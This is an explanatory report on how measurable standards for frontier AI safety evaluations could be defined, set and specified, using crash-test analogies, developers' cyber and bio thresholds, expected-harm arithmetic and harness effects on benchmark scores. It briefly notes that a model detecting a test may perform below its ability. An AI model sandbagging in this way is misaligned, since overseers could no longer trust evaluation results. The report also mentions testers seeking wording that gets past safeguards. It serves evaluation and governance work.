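# Measurable performance standards for frontier AI safety evaluations and who sets them

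## What a measurable safety standard is and who could set one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A safety evaluation of such a model is a structured test of a dangerous capability, a harmful tendency or the strength of a safeguard. A measurable standard adds a result that somebody must achieve and a body that decides whether they have. Cars have had both for decades. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, crashes new cars into a fixed barrier at 35 mph, with a belted dummy the size of an average man in the driver's seat and another the size of a small woman beside it, and evaluates the injury to the head, neck, chest and thigh. NHTSA combines the results with those from side and rollover tests into a rating of one to five stars, which any buyer can look up. There is no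 equivalent agreed test for frontier models.

Existing tests vary from one tester to the next. The Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by several large AI developers, says in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that current evaluations "differ substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology". Even the same named test can be run differently. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a public set of 500 programming tasks that measures skill, not safety. According to the forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI reported its scores on 477 of the tasks while Anthropic came to use all 500, and the number of trials behind Anthropic's published averages went from 5 to 25 and back to 5 over successive releases. Government testing bodies from ten jurisdictions met in San Diego in 2025, and *International consensus and open questions in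 AI evaluations*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, lists the principles they agree on: clear objectives, repeatable methods, and a separate report of each evaluation. The list doesn't include a score that a model has to reach or stay under.

Crash testing in the United States is used both to check cars against a legal minimum and to publish star ratings, which have no pass mark. The minimum comes from more than 60 Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. As NHTSA (2020) explains in a notice on its test procedures, Standard 208 caps the injury readings, such as the compression of the dummy's chest, in a crash of up to 35 mph, and nobody may sell a new car that exceeds the cap. The star rating compares a car with the fleet average, and a one-star car is legal to sell if it meets the federal minimum.

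Abdu and Jacobs argue in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that AI policy documents treat evaluations as though they were standards. The word "standard" implies a process of consensus, deliberation and expertise, and an evaluation that a developer built for its own use has not been through one.

### The five parts

A measurable standard needs a quantity, a test procedure, a threshold, a decision rule and a consequence. Standard 208 has all five, and NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a description of the agency's compliance office, sets out how the decision rule and the consequence work. A hypothetical standard for one dangerous AI capability, breaking into computer networks, could also have all five.

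| Part | Standard 208, belted frontal crash | Invented standard, network intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Injury readings on a dummy, such as chest deflection | Share of 100 secret intrusion tasks that the model completes |
| Test procedure | A crash at up to 35 mph under written conditions | One attempt per task, fixed tools and computing budget, safeguards switched off |
| Threshold | The maximum permissible reading | 20% |
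| Decision rule | Agency engineers investigate an apparent failure, and the agency rules on compliance | The model is over the threshold if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval reaches 20% |
| Consequence | Recall or legal action | No release until an outside body confirms that stated safeguards work |

Suppose a model completes 15 of the 100 tasks. If the rule defined no quantity and said only that a model must not give serious help to intruders, the developer and a critic could read the same transcripts and disagree in good faith about whether the model does.

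The percentage is meaningful only if the standard also specifies the test procedure. A model that scores 15% with one attempt per task would score about 80% with ten attempts, counting any success, if each attempt had an independent 15% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80). Real attempts are not independent, because the model will fail some tasks however often it tries, so the actual gap would be smaller. The two procedures could still easily put the same model on opposite sides of the 20% line.

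Without the threshold, the 15% figure describes the model but doesn't commit anyone to anything. Worse, the developer can decide whether 15% is high after seeing the result.

The decision rule is easier to overlook. The model's score of 15 is below the threshold of 20, so it would pass under a rule that used only the raw score. But if the 100 tasks are a random sample of the intrusions that matter, that score is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 23%. Because this range extends above 20%, the model counts as over the threshold under the invented rule. Neither rule is a statistical error, but they differ in whether the developer or the public bears the risk when the test is too small to settle the matter.

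And with no consequence attached, the developer could publish a score of 25%, release the model the same afternoon and break no rule.

A regulator can change one part and keep the others. When NHTSA revised its star ratings for model year 2010, after a public hearing and comments, it kept the 35 mph barrier crash but updated the dummies and the injury criteria. Before adding anything to the ratings, NHTSA also asks whether an objective test for it exists. The law requires NHTSA's binding standards to be stated in "objective terms", which a federal appeals court interpreted in 1972 to mean that instruments, not anyone's opinion, must determine compliance.

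The drawback of this kind of objectivity is that the test measures a proxy for safety. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2008) aims to reduce deaths and the severity of injuries, but its test measures forces and accelerations on dummies. The dummies stand in for people, and the staged crash stands in for many other crashes. A manufacturer may tune belts and airbags to the staged crash and do little to protect people in the others.

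### Performance, design and process standards

The hypothetical intrusion standard is a performance standard because it specifies the result and leaves the means open. Much regulation does not work this way. The usual definitions of the different types of standard come from ordinary industries. *Circular No. A-119*, the US Office of Management and Budget's policy on technical standards, contrasts performance standards with prescriptive standards, also called design standards, which may specify the materials to use or how to build an item.

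*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) describes a rule that vegetation must stay at least three feet from railway track. The railway can choose how to keep it back, and an inspector can check compliance with a tape measure. The paper also describes a looser rule, under which vegetation must not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility. Both are performance standards, but the looser one requires the inspector to use judgement. A rule requiring a hazard warning sign in a certain colour scheme, an example from a presentation by Coglianese, is a design standard. An inspector can check the sign at a glance, but it complies even if nobody heeds it.

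A process standard requires an organisation to plan, test or document, without fixing the result or the equipment. In food safety, for example, the producer has to write a plan that identifies its own hazards, put protective procedures in place, monitor them and record what it changes. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* calls such rules management-based and notes that other scholars had called them process-based.

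For a frontier model, a design standard might require a particular filter on questions about pathogens. A performance standard would limit how often the model gives dangerous answers to those questions. A process standard might require the developer to test for such answers and publish the results, so the developer could comply fully even if the results were alarming.

*Circular No. A-119* tells US agencies to prefer performance standards "where feasible and appropriate", but whether they are feasible for AI is disputed. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that uniform performance tests suit general-purpose models badly, because the models have too many uses, which change too fast, for a regulator to list the outputs that matter. They would rely mainly on process standards, citing evidence that food-safety planning rules reduced foodborne illness. But they say an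 AI-assisted braking system can face the same test as other brakes, and that a regulator could prescribe how a chatbot responds to requests for self-harm instructions, since that risk is well specified.

Their argument is strong against a single safety score for a model that does many different things, but much weaker against a standard for one named capability, which looks more like the exceptions. Even a standard for one capability faces a separate difficulty. Coglianese and colleagues observe that when the harm is a rare catastrophe, regulators cannot measure performance directly and have to predict it. Nobody can count the disasters a model would have caused, so its score on an intrusion test is at best evidence for a forecast.

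### Capability, safeguards and readiness

The same five parts can be used for tests of different things. A maximal capability evaluation, as the Frontier Model Forum calls it, measures the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards. It involves elicitation, in which testers use prompts, tools, further training and computing budget to try to bring out the model's full ability. A safeguard evaluation tests how well the safeguards work once they are in place, for instance by checking whether testers can find wording that gets past them. The Forum also describes uplift studies, in which one group of people attempts steps of a dangerous task with the model and a control group has only web search. The difference between the groups indicates how much risk the model adds.

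A high score on a capability test is a reason for concern, while a high score on a safeguard test is reassuring. In a standard, the capability result usually determines whether a duty begins, and the safeguard result determines whether the developer has met it. In the invented standard, the 20% threshold triggers the duty, and the developer meets it when the outside body confirms the safeguards. That confirmation would need its own metric and threshold.

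Readiness is an organisation's ability to prevent, contain or recover from a rare and severe event. The Forum's taxonomy, which covers models, systems and their effects on users, has no category for it. A model could do well on every capability and safeguard test even if the company running it had nobody on call. A readiness test might be an unannounced drill at three on a Sunday morning that records how many minutes a developer takes to cut a misbehaving AI agent off from the internet.

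### Who could write the standard, and who does the rest

Six kinds of body could write a standard for frontier models, and they differ in what they know and in what they can compel.

Developers know their own models best and already publish safety frameworks, which are policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards, but a company that writes its own framework chooses the standard it will be judged by. Industry groups can pool experience across companies, as the Frontier Model Forum does in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which it describes as "a snapshot of current practices". Formal standards bodies work by consensus, and *Circular No. A-119* calls for them to have openness, a balance of interests, due process and an appeals process. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that 11 jurisdictions have set up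 government testing institutes, which can employ specialists with no commercial stake in a model. Security agencies have secret knowledge of attackers and weapons that a realistic threshold may depend on, but they could hardly publish a test built on it. Legislatures can make a standard binding and may leave the figures to an agency, as the US Congress did with car safety.

A safety standard needs someone to write it, run the test, check the result and enforce the standard. American car safety divides these four roles among several parties. NHTSA writes the standard. The manufacturer certifies its own cars before sale, and may rely on simulations or engineering analysis if it takes reasonable care. NHTSA does not approve cars in advance, but it buys certified cars from dealers and contracts independent laboratories to test them. If a car appears to fail, the manufacturer can examine the car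 and the calibration of the instruments, and an NHTSA engineer analyses the data. A recall normally settles the matter. Otherwise, the case goes to the agency's lawyers, and there is a public hearing before any final decision.

With frontier models, a single company may write the threshold, run the test and judge the result. Proposals for reform can move one of these roles without changing the others. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* would have outside organisations run the tests and publish the scores, but the developer would still choose which tests they run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep access to non-public information. Such an evaluation requires somebody to have written the standards. Without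 a threshold, an auditor can find out whether a company's claims are true, but has no agreed basis for saying whether the model is safe enough.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US government's AI testing centre helps industry develop voluntary standards, leads unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers, and coordinates with defence and intelligence agencies. NIST does not list enforcement among the centre's functions.

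The division of roles can also shift when a test no longer fits a product. Standard 126, on electronic stability control, calls for a machine that turns the steering wheel through a set manoeuvre, but a driverless car may have no steering wheel. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that a manufacturer could not validly certify a car that the agency had no means of testing. NHTSA withdrew that view in 2020, and a manufacturer that acts in good faith and with reasonable care may now certify such a car even where the agency cannot run the exact procedure. The performance requirement did not change, but manufacturers took on more of the checking.

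## Choosing what to measure and where to set the threshold

The 20% threshold in the invented intrusion standard was arbitrary. Anyone defending a real threshold would have to explain how a model that completes a fifth of the tasks leads to harm, and how much. They would start from a harm scenario, such as a criminal gang using a model to break into a company's network and encrypt its files for ransom. They would then build a risk model, which lists the steps between the gang's first prompt and the company's loss and gives each a probability. Some of those probabilities depend on how capable the AI model is, and a test can serve as an indicator of them. For instance, the share of practice networks that the model takes over is evidence of how often a real break-in would succeed. The threshold is the value of the indicator at which the predicted harm exceeds what someone is willing to accept.

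In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommended using risk models in this way. They found that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and left out how likely that was. A threshold that ignores likelihood can be too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or their targets may have good defences.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

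A standard could also limit risk directly instead of using an indicator. Koessler and colleagues suggest that such a rule might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Aviation already has a limit of this kind. Under US guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

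A risk threshold directly limits the risk of harm, which is what people care about. It also lets developers use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and pathogens, so they are less likely to be strict about one and lax about the other by accident. But someone has to estimate the risk, and frontier models have produced few incidents to estimate it from.

Testers can check a capability threshold much more reliably, and developers mostly use this kind. But it doesn't account for conditions outside the model. The same ability does more damage if more people want to misuse it or if their victims are unprepared.

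A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose a systemic risk. A developer can forecast the number of operations before there is a finished model to test. But this number is a poor guide to harm because, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) points out, more compute doesn't always mean more risk.

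Koessler and colleagues would use a compute threshold to select models for closer scrutiny and a capability threshold to trigger safeguards. They would use a risk threshold to help set the capability threshold, but would not base a release decision on a risk estimate alone until such estimates become more reliable.

None of this determines how much risk is acceptable. Regulators often copy a figure from another industry, but the figures differ widely. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, regulators accept an annual likelihood of anywhere from one in a million to one in 100 billion for an accident that kills 1,000 people.

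The right threshold also depends on how much it covers. US regulators of rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If they had kept the limit of 30 in a million per hazard and split the three hazards into ten, the total permitted risk would have risen to 300 in a million without anyone deciding to accept more risk.

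### How three developers word their cyber thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the published cyber thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in July 2026. The comparison refers to zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and exploits, which are working methods of attacking through a flaw.

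| Developer and policy | What crosses the threshold | Compared with what attackers could do without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | No cyber threshold. In version 2.2 Anthropic wrote that the threshold and safeguards "are not clear at present", and it dropped the category in version 3.0 | Not applicable |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Yes |
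| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025), High | Removing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | No |
| OpenAI, same framework, Critical | Developing zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help, or planning and executing new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | No |

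Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The same model could exceed OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's threshold. Suppose it can run an entire intrusion against a reasonably hardened network, but attackers could do nearly as well with existing software. The model would exceed OpenAI's threshold, which is based on what the model can do, but might not exceed Google DeepMind's, which is based on how much harm the model adds.

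A starker difference between OpenAI and Anthropic arose in April 2026. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a High rating and introduced safeguards and a trusted-access programme. The model had completed an attack on a simulated corporate network, a test from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anterola and colleagues point out that this triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily, but outsiders had no published threshold to hold it to.

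Similarly worded biological thresholds can also differ in substance. The Frontier Model Forum found in 2025 that its member companies had converged on asking whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to create a biological threat, compared with other resources. Each company has to judge for itself what "significantly" means, and the companies chose different baselines. OpenAI compared the model with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with other publicly available research or tools. The baseline matters because a model may add much more to the tools of 2021 than to what anyone can find today.

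Each choice has a drawback. If the baseline is kept up to date, models could become steadily more dangerous while the measured difference stays flat. A baseline fixed to one year becomes less relevant over time to what an attacker would actually use. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if the baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company could excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the others'.

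OpenAI has kept its two cyber levels since the July comparison. In August 2026 it repeated the Critical definition almost word for word, and Astra was the first model to meet it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the whole framework. But OpenAI still used the levels in November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

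### Expected harm from cyberattacks

To compare thresholds that describe abilities with thresholds that describe harm, Anterola and colleagues convert both into dollars of expected harm per year. They take the idea of using expected harm from Koessler and colleagues, and the procedure from a methodology that Murray and colleagues published in 2025. As they describe it, the procedure is to define scenarios, build risk models, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators, estimate what AI adds and combine the results. For each kind of attack, the core of the calculation is one multiplication:

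expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The estimate for phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving up a password, is based on an assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI. If 10% succeed and each success costs $10,000, the harm is $80 billion. Nine other kinds of attack bring the total to $500 billion.

The harm due to AI is the harm with AI minus this baseline. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they assume 20% more phishing attempts, or 16 million, of which 12% succeed. The extra harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. The table gives the same calculation for all ten.

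| Attack | Attempts per year without AI | Success without AI | Harm per success | Extra attempts with AI | Success of extra attempts | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
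| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 50% | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $6 billion |
| Zero-day attacks on hardened organisations | 2,500 | 20% | $50 million | 5% | 1% | $63 million |
| Attacks through a software supplier | 700 | 10% | $500 million | 5% | 1% | $175 million |
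| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $7 million |
| National-scale compromise | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | 2% | 0.1% | $2 million |
| Total | | | | | | $67.9 billion |

The last column includes only the harm from extra attempts. It leaves out any benefit AI gives existing attackers, although the paper's general formula allows for one. If their success rates also rose to the new levels in the first six rows, the total would be $164.4 billion, more than twice as much. The calculation also ignores the help AI gives defenders, which would lower the total. If that help cancelled all the extra harm in the first four rows, about $18.25 billion would remain.

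The total also assumes that anyone can use the model through a public interface. For other kinds of release, the harm is multiplied by an exposure figure. This figure is 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and alter, and between 0.45 and 0.60 for a public interface with safety filters. Under trusted access, where the developer vets its customers, it ranges from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers to 0.09 for the most skilled, who are better at posing as legitimate users.

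Only two of these inputs come from outside evidence. Lukosiute and colleagues (2026) estimated the $500 billion using a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. Their 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60% success rate against large firms is Mythos Preview's result on the UK AISI network.

The authors acknowledge that the rest are their own assumptions. They chose the figures in the ten baseline rows so that the total would come to $500 billion. Even the 60% success rate was measured on a simulated network, and real companies may be harder to break into. The authors also estimated this rate at 8.4% by multiplying a ransomware study's figures for the chance of getting through each phase of an attack. Using 8.4% in both large-firm rows would reduce the total to about $52.4 billion.

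Changing the baseline matters more, because every result moves in proportion to it.

| Release | Extra harm if baseline is $100 billion | If $500 billion | If $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public interface | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
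| Trusted access | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The authors compare these results with $1 billion, a figure they take from the definitions of catastrophic risk in California and New York law. Across the whole range of baselines, the estimated harm is above $1 billion for public access and below it for trusted access. The trusted access result is fragile because its exposure figures are guesses, and with the highest baseline, the harm would pass $1 billion if they were only about 1.6 times too low. The calculation is more practical for setting a safeguard target. With the central baseline, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the harm down to $1 billion, and an auditor could look for evidence that they do.

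A more serious problem with the comparison is that California's $1 billion figure is for damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a total for a year. Nearly three quarters of that total comes from the first four rows, where each successful attack costs $550,000 or less. A single successful attack costs more than $1 billion only in the last two rows, which together add less than $10 million to the total. Most of the estimated damage therefore comes from a large volume of ordinary crime. The estimate for catastrophic attacks is low because the authors assume that a model like Mythos Preview barely helps the most sophisticated attackers.

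The calculation also doesn't identify the capability at which a duty should begin. If the model never completed the simulated attack, the two large-firm rows would fall to zero, but the total would still be about $49.9 billion. Anterola and colleagues accept that their proposed threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the simulated attack even once within a fixed computing budget, because no model had done so before 2026.

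To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, they also require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they specify, a single success in any number of attempts meets that condition.

### Why biology has no comparable number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with casualties in place of dollars, but they don't arrive at a number. Researchers can correct a wrong estimate of how often cybercrime succeeds because it happens every day, but successful, sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that the team puts the base rate at effectively zero. Experts would have to guess the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm, with no record of attacks to check their guesses against.

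Test results don't fill the gap. An attack has several stages, from planning to delivery, and its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. A model that doubled the chance of success at the planning stage would double the attack's overall chance of success, but that chance would still be very small. Many current tests cover the stages that depend mainly on information, and models already score close to the maximum on some of them. The authors found no test that covers every stage, leaves room for higher scores and has support from several companies.

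An uplift study comes closest. In Anthropic's trials, participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the twofold threshold Anthropic had set in advance. Evaluators then found the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance. A model that detects a test may also perform below its ability.

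The chain can also understate the risk. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of getting through is 19%, but a risk model with only one route would put it at 10%. There is also evidence that design tools and laboratory automation are weakening the physical barriers that now stop most people.

They instead specify a future threshold. It would apply if AI raised the estimated chance of completing the chain by more than a ratio fixed in advance, for example twofold, in the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios. The increase would have to come from the stages that currently hold attackers back. Nobody has yet produced the stage-by-stage estimates this would require.

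A threshold defined only in words can cover more than intended. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, its published account of that model's testing, that "many models already" give the kind of help its higher biological threshold describes when read literally. The company said this reading did not match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording.

### The speed of progress as a threshold

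Automated AI research, in which models do much of the work of developing better models, has no historical precedent and no single route to harm. Rapid progress could outpace defences in several areas at once. Anterola and colleagues base the threshold for this risk on how fast AI is improving rather than on expected harm.

All three developers already refer to the speed of progress in their policies. OpenAI's threshold is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of a model, but it doesn't include a figure.

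One paper proposes a common threshold of progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. It argues that this is equivalent to Anthropic's doubling if the doubling lasts a year. Both would put progress 12 months ahead of the trend, since a year at double speed yields 24 months' progress and three months at five times the usual speed yields 15. The equivalence depends on reading OpenAI's "several months" as three and on using the same baseline rate for both companies.

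Progress is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A company's rate of progress is the difference between the scores of its latest frontier model and an earlier one, divided by the time between their releases, which must be at least three months. The baseline comes from a fixed earlier period. If it moved with the latest results, steady acceleration would keep raising it and a model might never cross the threshold.

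Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index, 16 points above Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. An earlier 16-point gain, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took 357 days, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast as before (357 ÷ 134). Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the fivefold threshold.

A common minimum of this kind can be permissive. The 2.7 already exceeds the doubling in Anthropic's own policy, although that policy refers to a year's progress and requires a plausible link to automation. The index can't establish such a link, because a larger computing budget could produce the same jump. The paper proposing the index responds that faster progress may call for more safeguards whatever causes it. The measure also lags, because a new model's score reflects research done before the model was available to help, and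 a company could lower its measured rate by delaying a release.

### The objection of false precision

The total of $67.9 billion looks far more exact than the guesses behind it. Murray and colleagues' method gives each input a range and uses a simulation to carry those ranges through to the result, but Anterola and colleagues left that step for later and published single figures. This false precision is more dangerous if a release depends on the estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company would then have a reason to produce a low estimate, and that the uncertainty would let it do so while appearing rigorous.

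A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk based on a guess, whether or not it has written the number down. If it keeps its assumptions to itself, nobody outside the company can tell whether it expected 1% more phishing or 20%. Because Anterola and colleagues published their inputs, readers can work out that the total leaves out any benefit to existing attackers and that hardly any of it comes from catastrophic attacks.

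That is a strong argument for publishing the estimate, but it doesn't show that a release should depend on it. Koessler and colleagues suggest having regulators check companies' figures, or having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack without being asked for the overall risk, which would make it harder to steer the total. Neither measure would supply the missing data. For now, an estimate is most useful for showing how wide the uncertainty is. For example, including the uncertainty in the $500 billion baseline turns the safeguard target of 1.5% of public exposure into a range from about 0.7% to 7%, even if every other assumption is correct.

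## Specifying the test so that different testers get the same result

Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that fixes the computing budget for the simulated attack, but two competent testers could still get different results. One might let the model keep its working notes between steps, while the other deletes them after every command. Both would be following the rule, but the attack might succeed for only one of them.

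### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them. The tasks are turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal. It scores higher if it uses fewer moves. The benchmark measures general problem-solving rather than danger, but it allows an unusually clear comparison of two test set-ups.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's scores with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes tasks to a model, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. Astra scored 62.7% with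 the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

Those two runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% came from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". ARC Prize published the score and cost for every combination. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
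|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness alone accounts for a 36-point difference in score at max effort and a 45-point difference at high effort. With a pass threshold of 80%, Astra would have been below it in every run on the Standard harness and above it in every run on the Provider Adapter. Fixing the budget would not have removed the discrepancy either, because under a $20,000 cap, four of the Provider Adapter runs would have finished and none of the Standard runs would have.

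OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game from scratch each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra showed a similar effect.

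The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use them. For a test of a dangerous capability, though, the higher of the two scores is usually the relevant one, because an attacker will use whatever set-up works best.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had published the same comparison. Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7%.

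### What the specification has to fix

The invented intrusion standard gave its test procedure in one line. A fuller specification might look like this, again with arbitrary details.

| Element | Invented intrusion standard |
|---|---|
| Task set | 100 secret tasks, version 1.0 |
| Model version | The exact release, on the developer's own servers |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Elicitation | Two weeks of work by specialists on separate practice tasks |
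| Computing budget | $200 per attempt |
| Number of attempts | One per task |
| Scoring rule | Success if the model takes control of the target machine without finding a leaked answer |
| Human baseline | Professional security testers, with the same tasks and tools and a day for each task |
| What testers report | Score, confidence interval, all settings and full logs |

Most of these choices appear in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide draws on the work of government testing bodies and deals with automated tests, in which software or another model grades the answers.

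If the task set is not fixed, a tester can leave out awkward tasks or use an older version, and testers' percentages will then refer to different sets of tasks. The Network recommends numbering versions so that anyone can trace a result to the exact test used.

Testers also need to specify the model version carefully. Several companies may offer a model under the same name, but some compress it to save money or limit how much text it can take in. A tester who unknowingly used a degraded copy would underestimate the model's abilities. The Network suggests running a few tasks first and investigating if the results differ much from the developer's published scores.

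With safeguards on, a model may refuse a task it could easily do, and testers would score that refusal as zero, the same as a failure. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a developer who publishes only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypasses the safeguards.

Elicitation is harder to standardise. Giving every model the same prompt may be unfair, because the prompt may suit one model and confuse another. The International Network therefore separates grading, which should always be the same, from prompts and settings, which may need to vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do. A standard could fix how much effort testers put into finding good prompts and let them choose the prompts themselves.

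Testers will inflate the score if they try out prompts on the same questions they later report. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. With a set of 100 tasks, that might leave only 25 for the final score. If the model completed 4 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 6% to 35%. A small test would do better with separate practice tasks.

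If a test does not fix the computing budget, a developer can choose a setting that uses little compute and report a reassuring score. In the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort. The model scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort, so a tester cannot assume that the setting that uses the most compute gives the highest score.

The number of attempts matters partly because a model's answers vary. According to the Network, they can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of how providers batch requests. The specification also has to say how to combine repeated attempts. Suppose one model always completes the same half of the tasks and never the rest, while another has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Both average 50%. But if one success in ten attempts counts as a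 pass, the first model still scores 50% while the second scores 99.9%, which makes the second much more useful to an attacker who can retry freely.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) reports that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, but their results varied in different ways. When the models answered the same question repeatedly, they were more consistent on the set that involved reading simple tables. Their results varied less from one question to the next on the set that involved judging logical arguments.

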